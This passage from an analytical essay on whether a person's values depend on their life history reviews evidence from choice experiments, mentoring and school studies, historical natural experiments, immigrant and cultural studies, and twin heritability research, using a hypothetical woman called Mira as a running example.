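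In practice it is hard to distinguish discovering a taste from acquiring one. Chapman and Gneezy say that a single try can reveal a preference, whereas an acquired taste takes repeated exposure and often has to overcome a dislike. But they also discuss skiing, which frightens beginners and thrills people who have become good at it. They count this as discovering a preference that was there all along, once the skier has enough skill to notice it. Stigler and Becker would call it a growing stock of skill. A third person could say that the months of practice created the liking, and the skier's behaviour would be the same in all three cases. (It is a further question whether some experiences change a person so much that she could not have judged them beforehand.)

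### The same offers in a different order

Two versions of a person with the same skills, knowledge and preferences can still end up with different things and refuse to exchange them.

At eighteen, village Mira works in her uncle's shop. She cares about living near her family and about pay, but has no rate for trading one against the other. On a rough scale, the shop scores 1 for closeness and 1 for pay, a nursing course in the next town scores 3 and 2, and an apprenticeship with a surveyor scores 2 and 3. She would leave the shop for either the course or the apprenticeship. She has no preference between those two, and she gives up what she has only for something she prefers.

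If the nursing course comes up first, she takes it, and a month later she turns down the surveyor because surveying is worse for closeness. If the surveyor asks first, she goes with him and turns down nursing because it pays less. She has the same incomplete preference in both cases, and only the order of the offers differs, but an observer who saw both outcomes would think they came from opposite preferences.

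Mira the nurse is not indifferent between the two jobs. If she valued them equally, a small rise in the surveyor's pay would persuade her to switch. But if the surveyor's score for pay rose from 3 to 3.1, she would still refuse, because surveying would still take her further from home. Her refusal is not foolish either. She never accepts a job worse than the one she has, so no series of offers could lead her back to the shop.

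She already knows what both jobs are like, so more information would not help her. Even a fully informed person could therefore end up in different places depending on her history. This would not mean that her values differ, at least on the day she turns down the second offer.

### Prices from a random number

When people without a settled preference have to state one, their answer may depend on something arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would pay that much for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. They had a real chance of having to buy at the price they named. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered an average of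 $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 among the fifth with the lowest.

Yet nearly everybody offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the cheaper one. The students seemed to know which things were worth more but not how much any of them was worth, and the random number, or anchor, determined the amount. So a person's choices can be consistent with each other even if an accident determined where they started. Even if each of the two Miras has a coherent set of values, that does not show that either set had to be as it is.

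Later researchers found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used a similar procedure and found very weak anchoring for common market goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated another of the original experiments, in which students named the payment they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), *Anchoring in Economics*, found a moderate average effect across many studies. Anchors probably influence prices, but by less than the threefold difference for the keyboard suggests.

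It is also unclear whether an anchor changes a preference. A student who has no idea what a keyboard costs may treat any number as a hint about its price. None of these experiments showed that students with high numbers liked the keyboard more once they owned it.

### Choosing and then liking

A choice made for a trivial reason may still affect what a person likes afterwards. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956), 225 women rated eight household products, such as a toaster and a radio. Each woman chose one of two products to keep and then rated all eight again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one, and the gap widened most when the two had started with similar ratings. Psychologists took this to mean that people reduce the discomfort of a hard choice by persuading themselves that they chose well. If so, Mira's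 preferences would soon differ depending on whether she became a nurse or a surveyor.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that people's ratings of two items would move apart after a choice even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a radio, but she is distracted and rates both at 5. She then chooses the toaster because she already liked it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 6 and 4. The gap has grown from 0 to 2, although her liking for each item has stayed the same.

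Chen and Risen had some people rate the options twice before choosing. Between the two ratings, the option a person later chose rose relative to the one she later rejected. The choice could not have caused this change, because she had not made it yet. Any real effect of choosing must therefore be measured by how much larger the change is in the usual procedure, where people choose between the two ratings.

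Researchers have since run many experiments that avoid the problem. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of them, with about 2,200 participants, and found an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing does seem to change liking, though by less than the older studies suggested. The change can also last. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot and colleagues, 2012) found that imaginary choices between holiday destinations still affected how much people liked the destinations two and a half to three years later, but only when people had made the choices themselves.

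For Mira, this means that an outside circumstance, the order in which two job offers arrived, could decide which job she took and then modestly change what she likes.

### Which songs become popular

Other people's choices also matter. In the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The experimenters randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", each of which also showed how often its earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

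Every world began with the same songs and all counts at zero, but different songs became hits. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality had some influence, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. The process resembles a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball of one colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, except that some songs had an advantage from the start.

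The results are about group downloads and don't show that anyone's taste in music changed. Krumme and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and concluded that download counts affected which songs people tried but hardly affected whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. On that reading, the experiment shows a crowd influencing preference discovery. Visitors in different worlds may have had the same tastes and found different songs to satisfy them.

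In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. An accident of history seems to have more lasting effects when the options are close in quality than when one of them is much better.

### How a means becomes an end

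None of these experiments explains how a child comes to care about something for its own sake. Rigoli and Lennon (2025) offer a theory in *Cultural Incentive Learning*. They distinguish a person's beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes from how good or bad she finds those outcomes. Learning that the fridge contains chocolate changes only her beliefs. They propose two kinds of learning through which culture changes what people find good.

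In conditioned reinforcement, something neutral becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before something naturally rewarding. Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which rats repeatedly saw a visual signal before they received sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar repellent by pairing it with a drug that caused sickness. Afterwards, the rats repeatedly pressed a lever that produced the signal but no sugar. They no longer wanted sugar, so the signal had become an end in itself. In a related experiment, children only watched other children receive a reward after a signal, but they too later worked for the signal.

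The other kind is imitation. Children aged three to five received plastic discs for correct answers, and at first the discs did not improve their performance. Then they watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children did to earn them. After that, the discs improved their performance. Rigoli and Lennon infer that the children guessed what their peers wanted and began to want it themselves. The experiment is less conclusive than the one with rats, because a child who sees others collecting discs might suppose that discs can be exchanged for something good. In that case, she has formed a new belief about discs and still wants only what she wanted before.

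Rigoli and Lennon raise the same doubt about adults. A man who copies the haircut of somebody he admires may have come to like the haircut, or he may want other people to like him. They say nobody yet knows when copying a prestigious person creates a new end rather than only a new means.

If the theory is right, conditioned reinforcement should weaken path dependence and imitation should strengthen it. Conditioned reinforcement makes values depend on present circumstances. A medieval serf whose lord punishes disobedience comes to value obedience for itself, but if the lords lose their power, new experiences will gradually teach him or his children something else. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that this happened after the Black Death, when labour was scarce and peasants began to demand freedom. Imitation slows change because people adopt the values of those around them, and it can preserve a taboo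 long after the original reason for it has gone. Two villages with the same soil and climate could keep different fasts for centuries if the people in each copy one another. These historical cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because other explanations fit them too.

Village Mira's attitude to debt might have come from seeing a lender take her neighbour's field, or from hearing all the adults she admired speak of borrowers with contempt. The theory predicts that after a move to the city, safe loans would slowly wear away the attitude if it came from seeing the field taken, while new friends would wear it away if it came from the adults she admired.

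### From songs to family duty

In an earlier paper, *The psychology of ultimate values* (2021), Rigoli applied the idea of means becoming ends to the purposes that organise a whole life. He proposes that people are born with likes and dislikes, such as liking food and esteem and disliking pain. They then look for a general aim that would satisfy these across the situations they expect to face. Once they settle on one, they pursue it for its own sake, even when another aim would serve them better.

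Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury. Rigoli makes up probabilities that each aim will be rewarding in three settings. Conquest has a 0.9 chance on the battlefield, 0.9 in the public square and 0.4 in the palace, while luxury has chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Conquest is the best choice for a young man who expects to spend equal time in each setting. If he instead expects to spend a share p of his life in the palace and divide the rest equally between the other two, luxury has better odds than conquest when 0.6p + 0.25(1 − p) is greater than 0.4p + 0.9(1 − p), which happens once p exceeds about 0.76. The same boy, raised to expect a life mostly in the palace, would have adopted a different aim and kept to it even on the battlefield, though his inborn likes were unchanged. This is a model and not evidence, but it shows how a universal human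 nature could produce lasting differences in what people live for.

We can infer almost nothing about how easily a value like Village Mira's changes from the sizes of the effects in the experiments on prices and songs. Few people have ever thought about what a trackball is worth, but Village Mira has heard thousands of times what a daughter owes her parents, has acted on it, and would lose her neighbours' respect if she stopped. Neither a random number nor a download count would shift her view.

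A value that is hard to shift in an adult may still have depended on her history. An adult who grew up speaking Tamil won't lose it by hearing an hour of Finnish, but she would have spoken Finnish if she had grown up in Helsinki. In some respects deep values may depend more on history than tastes do. One mouthful can correct a mistaken belief about sushi, but correcting a mistaken belief about which kind of life one would find worthwhile takes longer, because trying another faith or another kind of family takes years. The pattern in Delaney and colleagues' game, in which people never return to what they have underestimated, should therefore be more common with ways of life than with fruit.

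Most of these experiments also measured prices, ratings or downloads, which can change while a person's ends stay the same. The rat results come closest to showing that a new end has formed, but the rats acquired only a liking for a visual signal. Experimenters cannot randomly assign newborns to a village or a city and wait forty years, so evidence about deep values must come mostly from people whose upbringings differed for reasons they did not choose.

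## Evidence from childhood, political systems and culture

Generous mothers tend to have generous children. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, measured prosociality, a mixture of generosity, trust and helpfulness, in 418 German mothers and their children. When one mother scored a standard deviation higher than another, her child scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, which makes it possible to compare effects on different scales.)

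The children may have learned generosity at home, but they also inherited half their genes from their mothers, and a mother and child usually share an income and a neighbourhood. A considerate child may also make its mother more considerate. People choose where to live, which would complicate a comparison between Mira's village and the city. If the villagers who disliked tradition had all left for the city, the two places would differ in their values even if living in them had never changed anyone's mind.

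Random assignment solves these problems. When a lottery decides which children get some experience, the two groups have similar genes, parents and neighbourhoods on average, so a later difference that is too large to be chance must come from the experience. To study whole upbringings, researchers rely on natural experiments, in which an event outside people's control, such as a new border or the date of a school reform, divides them into groups. These events can change people's lives far more than an experimenter could, but researchers have to argue that the event divided people as randomly as a lottery would have.

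Studies of both kinds can test claim (a), that a person's present values depend on their life history. Those that follow people for long enough also bear on (b), that the resulting differences last through life. None of the best-known studies tests (c), that the differences would survive full information and reflection, because none gave participants full information or years to reflect. Many of them also measured beliefs, such as whether other people can be trusted. A bad experience can make someone stop trusting strangers without changing how much she cares about them.

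### A year with a mentor

In 2011, Kosse and colleagues wrote to families in Bonn and Cologne with children aged seven to nine and offered them a chance to join a mentoring programme called Balu und Du. Of the interested families, 590 had a low income, little education or a single parent, and had completed a first interview. The researchers randomly chose 212 of these for the programme, and the other 378 formed the control group. The mentors were volunteers, mostly university students, who spent about one afternoon a week with a child, cooking, visiting the zoo or just talking. On average, children met their mentors 23 times for a total of about 92 hours, less than 2 per cent of a child's waking hours in a year.

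Before and after the programme, each child played three games in which it divided "stars" between itself and a child it would never meet. In the simplest game, the child chose between one star each and two stars for itself. The children could exchange their stars for toys, and charities in Cologne, Bonn and Togo gave toys to the recipients, who were real children. The children also said how strongly they agreed with statements such as "One can trust other people", and their mothers rated how kind and helpful they were. The interviewers did not know which families had been offered a mentor.

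Soon after the programme ended, the children in the mentoring group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child in the mentoring group scored higher than about 61 per cent of the control group. A quarter of the mentoring group never got a mentor, and the estimated effect on those who did was 0.40 standard deviations. Children from better-off families scored 0.23 higher than the control group, so the programme closed the gap between richer and poorer children.

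Two years later the difference was 0.22, which CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that reviews such programmes, describes as a small effect. The mentors had clearly done more than improve the children's mood for a while, but two years is too short to tell whether the effect will last for life. If it kept shrinking at the rate it did from 0.27 to 0.22, less than 0.01 would be left after thirty years. But the drop could be due to chance, and the effect might not be shrinking at all. The experiment is strong evidence for (a), but it supports (b) only up to about age eleven.

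It is less clear that the children's values changed. Trust is a belief, and a child who has spent a year with a reliable stranger has new evidence that strangers are reliable. The mothers' ratings rose too little to rule out chance. The star games are better evidence, because the children gave away more to an anonymous child who could give nothing back. They may have come to care more about other children, or they may have learned that adults expect children to share.

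Other results suggest that the children were copying their mentors. The mentors scored more than a standard deviation higher on prosociality than the mothers of the poorer children, but were about as patient and as willing to take risks. The mentored children became more prosocial than the control group, but no more patient or willing to take risks. The effect on prosociality was also larger for children whose mothers scored low on it. Kosse and colleagues estimate that contact with a more prosocial adult explains about 40 per cent of the effect, and more time in activities such as conversation and board games another 20 per cent. These shares are less certain than the overall effect, because the experimenters did not randomly vary how prosocial each mentor was.

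Mentoring also affected the children's honesty and schooling. *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty* (Abeler, Falk and Kosse, 2021) reports an effect on honesty about four years after a year-long mentoring programme. *Mentoring and Schooling Decisions* (Falk, Kosse and Pinger, 2025) reports that children from poorer families who were given a mentor were 20 per cent more likely to enter the academic track of the German school system. The University of Würzburg gives the difference as eleven percentage points and says it was still there after five years.

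Going to a different school could make a change in values last, although it is not itself such a change. A child on the academic track spends years with different classmates and teachers, so a year of mentoring might affect an adult's values mainly through the experiences it led to, even if the mentor's direct influence had faded long before.

### Rivals and textbooks

Another experiment made children's surroundings less friendly. In 2016, the Chilean government expanded PACE, a policy that guarantees a university place to the top 15 per cent of pupils in each participating school. The government randomly chose 64 of 221 newly eligible schools, all of which served disadvantaged pupils. *The Persistent Effect of Competition on Prosociality* (Kosse, Rajan and Tincani, 2023) compared these with 64 schools that the policy did not cover. Pupils in the comparison schools had to do well in a national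 exam to get into university, so their classmates' results hardly affected their chances. Pupils in the PACE schools spent their last two years of school competing with their classmates for the guaranteed places.

At the end of those two years, 5,371 pupils answered questions about reciprocity, altruism and trust. Pupils in the PACE schools scored lower on all three, although the evidence for a difference in altruism was weak. Four years later they were still less prosocial, both towards former classmates and towards people who had never been their rivals. Kosse, Rajan and Tincani conclude that the competition changed the pupils' character and not only their behaviour at school.

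This supports (a), and (b) up to the age of about 22. It also shows that people can still change in their late teens. But the pupils described themselves in a survey. Two years among rivals might also teach anyone that people are less trustworthy than they had thought, and that change in beliefs could explain the lower trust and perhaps some of the lower reciprocity. It would explain the lower altruism less well, but that was the least certain of the three results.

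Governments also try to shape values directly. Chinese provinces introduced new textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, and the government openly intended them to influence young people's political views. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they did, using a survey of about 2,000 students at Peking University.

Suppose one province introduced the books in 2006 and another in 2007. In the first province, pupils who started in 2006 used the new books and those who started in 2005 used the old ones. The two year groups might also differ for other reasons, such as something in the news. In the second province, both year groups used the old books, so any difference between them comes from those other reasons. Subtracting it from the difference in the first province leaves the effect of the books, provided that nothing else changed in only one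 of the provinces.

The books often had the effect that the government wanted. According to an early summary of the study, quoted by the economist Chris Blattman on his blog, students who had used them had different views of democracy and political participation, trusted officials more and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed. The results support (a) for political attitudes but provide little evidence about (b), because the participants were still students. Most of the attitudes also depend on beliefs, for instance about how markets work. The reform also changed the university entrance exam, so some students may simply have remembered the approved answers.

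### Bad markets and formative years

People who lived through the Great Depression have a reputation for avoiding shares. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2009) tested whether people who have experienced poor stock market returns are generally less likely to own shares. They calculated a weighted average of the returns over each person's life, then compared people of different ages in the same year. In the early 1980s, for example, young Americans had mostly known the disappointing markets of the 1970s, and relatively few of them owned shares. After the boom of the 1990s, young people were relatively likely to own them.

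The published version of *Depression Babies* covers 1960 to 2007. People who had experienced low stock market returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money into them. They were also more pessimistic about future returns, so a change in beliefs could explain much of their caution. People who had experienced low bond returns were less likely to own bonds, and this also looks more like a belief about bonds than a general dislike of risk.

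Recent returns had the strongest effect, but returns early in life still mattered decades later. Suppose, as an invented example, that when people think about shares, they weight each past year of their life by their age at the time. The year when a woman was 20 then makes up 6.7 per cent of her weighted average when she is 25, but only 1.1 per cent when she is 60. If people learn in this way, (b) is true only in a weak sense, because the effect of different early experiences lasts through life but keeps shrinking as they add new years.

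According to the formative-years hypothesis, by contrast, what happens in early adulthood has a special and lasting influence. This is hard to test with recessions because people who were twenty in a recession also belong to a particular generation, which may differ from others for other reasons. In *Growing up in a Recession*, Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2014) therefore used the fact that recessions hit some parts of the United States harder than others. They compared people of the same age, interviewed in the same year between 1972 and 2010, who had started adult life in better or worse local conditions.

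Giuliano and Spilimbergo found that people who had experienced a recession when young were more likely to think that success depends on luck rather than effort, to want the government to redistribute income, and to vote for left-wing parties. The effects were strongest for recessions experienced between the ages of 18 and 25. They also found supporting evidence in a survey of Americans from the high school class of 1972 and in data from 37 countries. A later replication, *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession on attitudes towards redistribution*, confirmed the results for redistribution in the original surveys and in another international one, but the results for other attitudes were less clear.

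The effects lasted a long time, so this is better evidence for (b) than a two-year or four-year follow-up. But it mostly concerns attitudes that rest on beliefs. Someone who has watched hard-working friends lose their jobs has a reason to think that luck matters, and may then support redistribution without caring more about the poor than before. Self-interest could also play a part. A recession at this age has lasting effects on incomes and careers, according to Columbia Business School's account of related research on attitudes to immigrants, and people who earn less have more to gain from redistribution.

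A review by Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2024) treats the formative-years hypothesis and learning from experience as separate theories. They make different predictions about Mira, whose father lost his shop when she was seventeen. If the years around twenty are formative, the loss might make her permanently anxious about money. If she learns at the same rate throughout life, twenty-five prosperous years should undo most of that anxiety. Both theories could be right about different things. Investors find out every year how shares have done, but few people ever get clear evidence about how much of success is luck, so an early opinion about luck may last because nothing corrects it.

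### East and West Germans

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist government and West Germans mostly under a capitalist one. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. They also wanted more redistribution, which their economic circumstances did not fully explain. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism for longest. It was shrinking, but Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

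In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023), Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar used data from 27 years after reunification and found that East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans. The gap had narrowed, but more and more slowly, so the original estimate of when it would close may have been too optimistic. Even East and West Germans born after reunification differed, which suggests that parents had passed on their attitudes.

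In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) object that the border did not divide similar populations. Data from before the Second World War already show social and economic differences along the future border. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two regions differently, and a fifth of the East German population fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

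Emigration alone could produce a gap. Suppose that half of all East Germans favoured a strong state at first, and that twenty of every hundred then left, only four of whom favoured one. That leaves 46 supporters among eighty people, or 57.5 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The larger gap among older people doesn't settle the matter, because they had lived under communism for longer but had also grown up closer to the time before communism, when the regions already differed. Becker and colleagues recommend reading the evidence more cautiously, but do not claim that communism had no effect.

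The German evidence still gives some support to (a), because forty-five years of different schools, jobs and newspapers probably left some trace. Whether it supports (b) depends on how the gap has narrowed. If individual East Germans changed their minds after 1990, their earlier attitudes were not permanent. But if the gap narrowed because older people died and younger people grew up with different views, (b) could be true of everyone who had been an adult under communism. Beliefs are again a possible explanation, since an NBER summary of the study suggests the effect could come from schools that taught the virtues of communism.

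Reunification gave East Germans years of first-hand experience of the other system. They learned more about the life they had not led than participants in most studies do, but they were still far from fully informed. The gap may have narrowed because people learned new facts or because they got used to new surroundings.

A study of Germans also gives a rare hint that the effect of an experience depends on what came before it. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that people raised in West Germany were more likely to own shares if the economy had grown quickly during their lives, but this was not true of people with a communist upbringing. The study did not test whether order matters, because nobody in it had the same experiences in the opposite order. Few studies come any closer. The experimenters in Germany and Chile each added one experience at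 one age. To test for order, they would need to give some children a mentor and then a competitive school, give others the same two experiences in reverse, and compare the groups afterwards.

### Daughters of immigrants

If Mira's parents had emigrated before she was born, she would have grown up under another country's laws and in another economy, but with parents from the village. Economists use families like this to separate the influence of culture from that of institutions.

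Fernández and Fogli (2009), in *Culture*, studied American women whose parents had immigrated. For each woman, they looked up how many women had worked in her parents' country of origin and how many children women there had. These figures predicted how much the daughters worked and how many children they had, even among women with similar education and husbands. The job market in the parents' country could not directly affect a woman living in the United States, so Fernández and Fogli attribute the connection to beliefs and preferences her family had brought with them.

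Fernandez and Fogli considered whether the women might instead differ in skills that their education did not reflect, and thought this unlikely. They also found that the connection was stronger in ethnic groups whose members tended to live in the same neighbourhoods. Some of the influence may therefore have come from neighbours the women still had as adults rather than from their childhood. The study supports (a) but is weaker evidence for (b), because it doesn't show what would happen to women who moved away. It also measured behaviour, which cannot show whether a daughter who stayed at home valued domestic life for itself or believed, for example, that children suffer when their mothers work.

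Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so societies that farmed with ploughs tended to leave fieldwork to men, while women did more of it where people farmed with hoes. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) found that the descendants of plough users have less equal views about the roles of men and women today, and that fewer women in these groups have jobs, run businesses or take part in politics. The pattern appears between countries, between districts of the same country and between ethnic groups in the same district. It also appears among the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who have never lived in the country where their ancestors ploughed.

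Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues compared places by how well their soil and climate suited the crops that benefit most from ploughing, since attitudes to women could not have affected the climate. Places better suited to these crops tend to have less equal attitudes to women today. This is good evidence about the plough only if such land did not affect gender roles in some other way, for instance by making people richer.

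Even if the plough had this effect, that would not show that any individual's values are permanent, because a norm can outlive everyone who holds it if each generation copies the last. The children of immigrants still differed despite growing up in another country, but their parents came from the old one, so the influence on them was also recent. The study therefore supports (a) more than (b). People may also have inherited beliefs about what women can do, as well as ideals about what women should do.

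### Are the patterns real?

The economist Morgan Kelly, in *Understanding Persistence*, doubts the statistics behind many studies that trace present-day differences to the distant past. Nearby places tend to be alike in many ways, including climate, religion, income and attitudes. If two unrelated things are both more common in the north of a continent than in the south, they will appear connected.

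Neighbouring places also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated places. Suppose a researcher has data from a hundred districts in ten clusters, and the districts within each cluster are practically identical. She effectively has ten observations. The usual formula for the standard error divides the spread of the data by the square root of the number of observations, so counting 100 instead of 10 makes her standard error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The t statistic is the size of an effect divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat a value above about 2 as significant. If she reports a t of 3.3, the correct value is about 1.0, which could easily be due to chance.

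The example is extreme, but Kelly, in *The standard errors of persistence*, found the same problem when he generated random maps and tested whether one could predict another. The t statistics were far too high, even though the maps were unrelated. He then examined 25 published studies. *Understanding persistence* (2020), the slides for a talk on this work, lists 14 of them with a t statistic above 3.3. When Kelly allowed for broad geographical trends, the effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant.

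Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Persistence*, replies that some of these criticisms are mistaken. He agrees that researchers often credit the wrong cause, or try many analyses and publish the one that finds an effect. But he concludes from his survey of the field that persistence is real, and calls for more research on how it works and when it breaks down. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, still suspect that many of the unusually strong results come from inadequate controls for geography, and propose a new method for analysing such data.

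Studying the children of immigrants does not fully avoid the problem. They may live on the same street in Chicago, but their ancestors came from countries that resembled neighbouring countries in many ways besides farming, and any of these could have shaped what the family passed on. The mentoring experiment doesn't have this weakness, because a lottery in Bonn can put two children from the same street into different groups. However, it changed only one year of their lives, while the studies of culture concern differences that people live with from birth.

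## What different lives leave in common

The two Miras have the same genes, like identical twins who went to different families soon after birth. In the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, real twins separated this way filled in a questionnaire about how conservative they were. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, which summarises the results, gives a heritability of 0.56. If the twins' homes were no more alike than any two homes, then when one identical twin scored one standard deviation above average, the other tended to score about 0.56 standard deviations above it.

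Identical twins raised apart can still have fairly similar politics. The two Miras might be less alike than these twins, because a farming village and a large city probably differ more than most pairs of adoptive homes.

### Twins who grow up together

Separated twins are rare, so most researchers compare identical and fraternal twins who grew up together. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to the extra shared genes.

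Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, explain the usual model. It divides the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share due to genes, C is the share due to surroundings that twins have in common, such as their parents, and E is the rest. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C. The correlations between twins should therefore be:

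identical twins: r = A + C

fraternal twins: r = A/2 + C

A, also called heritability, is then twice the difference between the two correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins at 0.4, A is 0.4, C is 0.2 and E is 0.4.

The model assumes that identical twins do not have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins in any way that affects the trait. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, the formula counts some environmental influence as genetic. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested whether the environment alone could explain why twins have similar ideologies, and found little support for the idea. The Minnesota estimate also helps address this problem, because it comes from twins who grew up apart.

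Twin studies in different cultures have estimated that genes explain between 30 and 64 per cent of the differences in political attitudes, according to *Political Attitude and Fertility*. Estimates for economic preferences are usually lower. Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues measured how twins behaved in experiments and estimated that genes explain about 20 per cent of the differences in both giving and risk taking (*Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, 2009). Kettlewell and colleagues combined the earlier studies of risk taking and got 25 per cent.

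The evidence on patience is less clear. The earlier studies together suggest a heritability of 38 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 59 per cent. The answer also depends heavily on how one measures patience. In their experiment with Australian adult twins, Kettlewell and colleagues found no genetic influence on patience once they allowed for people's attitudes to risk, while the family environment explained 33 per cent of the differences. Without that adjustment, the influence appeared to be genetic instead.

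Estimates from DNA are much lower than those from twins. Kettlewell and colleagues cite Linnér and colleagues (2019), who had data on more than 900,000 people. Genes explained only 5 per cent of the differences in whether people called themselves willing to take risks, and 16 per cent of the differences in an index of risky behaviour. These figures are probably too low, because the method misses rare genetic variants and a single yes-or-no question is a crude measure. But the twin estimates could also be too high, which would explain some of the gap.

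### What heritability does not mean

A heritability of 0.4 for conservatism means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in conservatism within a particular population at a particular time, not that 40 per cent of Mira's conservatism comes from her genes.

Suppose we score people from 0 to 10 on how strictly they fast, and half the people in each place have an inborn trait, such as self-control, that makes them stricter. In the village, people with the trait score 10 and the others score 8. In the city, people with the trait score 2 and the others score 0. Heritability is 100 per cent in both places, because the trait explains all the variation within each. Yet Mira would score eight points higher in the village than in the city, whichever genes she had. If a study pooled equal numbers of people from both places, the variance would be 17, genes would account for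 1 of that, and heritability would fall to about 6 per cent.

A gene's effect can also depend on the society. A girl born with a tendency to copy the people she admires might become devout in a village where they all pray and secular in a city where none of them do, so her genes would make the two Miras less alike. Some evidence suggests that surroundings affect how much genetic differences show. In a group of German twins aged 11 to 25, genes explain much of the variation in political interest among boys but less of it among girls. This may be because girls get less encouragement to follow politics, so those with a genetic leaning towards it have less opportunity to develop it.

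A heritable trait can still respond to experience. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* reports that altruism and trust are both substantially heritable. Yet a year with a mentor made German children more prosocial.

Twin studies also miss genetic influences that everyone shares. If nearly all parents love their children because humans evolved to do so, parental love varies little, and its heritability might be close to zero. Twin studies may therefore be unable to detect many of the values that Mira would hold in every possible life. They also miss influences that reach a whole population. If every child in a country reads the same textbook, the book may affect all of them without making them differ.

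### Leaving home

The influence of the family seems to change with age. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, combined data on twins followed through childhood and adolescence with data on adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before early adulthood, while the family environment mattered increasingly between the ages of 9 and 17. A sizeable genetic influence appeared among people in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, and it stayed about the same for the rest of adult life. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes a similar result in twins aged 9 to 75, with identical twins becoming more alike than fraternal twins only after about age 20.

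On this evidence, parents strongly influence a seventeen-year-old's politics, but part of that influence fades once she moves out. At least for political attitudes and the kinds of families studied, this supports claim (a), that present values depend on life history, and counts against claim (b), that the resulting differences last through life. The two Miras might disagree about politics more at seventeen than at forty.

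But village Mira may never leave home, since three generations of her family share a house. Genes may also influence adults partly through the company they choose. If Mira has an inborn love of novelty, she will look for unconventional friends in either life, but the village may have only a few. An inborn tendency makes her two lives more alike only where she can act on it in both.

### Why identical twins differ

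Identical twins raised in the same home still disagree about many things. Researchers call the cause the non-shared environment (E in the model), which includes different friends, teachers, illnesses and love affairs, as well as luck. If two people with the same genes and parents come to value different things, Mira's values could have turned out differently even if she had never left the village.

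But E exaggerates this because it also includes measurement error. Suppose that identical twins always had the same attitude to risk, but people often misread questions or ticked boxes carelessly. The twins' answers might correlate at only 0.7. The model would then attribute 30 per cent of the variation to the non-shared environment, even though no experience had made the twins' attitudes differ.

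Measurement error is a serious problem in studies of risk taking. Kettlewell and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40 per cent of the variation in experimental measures of risk preference is noise. If genes explain 25 per cent of all the variation, and only 60 per cent of that variation is real, then genes explain 25/60, or about 42 per cent, of the real differences between people. Kettlewell and colleagues found something close to this in their own experiment. After they estimated the error and removed it, genes explained 36 to 48 per cent of the differences in risk aversion, and the shared family environment explained 8 to 15 per cent. That left at least 37 per cent for experiences that twins do not share.

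So error explains some, but not all, of the apparent effect of individual experience. The rest might be temporary. A twin who has just lost money may be more cautious than her sister this month but no different from her next year. To find out whether such differences last, researchers have to ask the same people again later.

### Asking the same people three times

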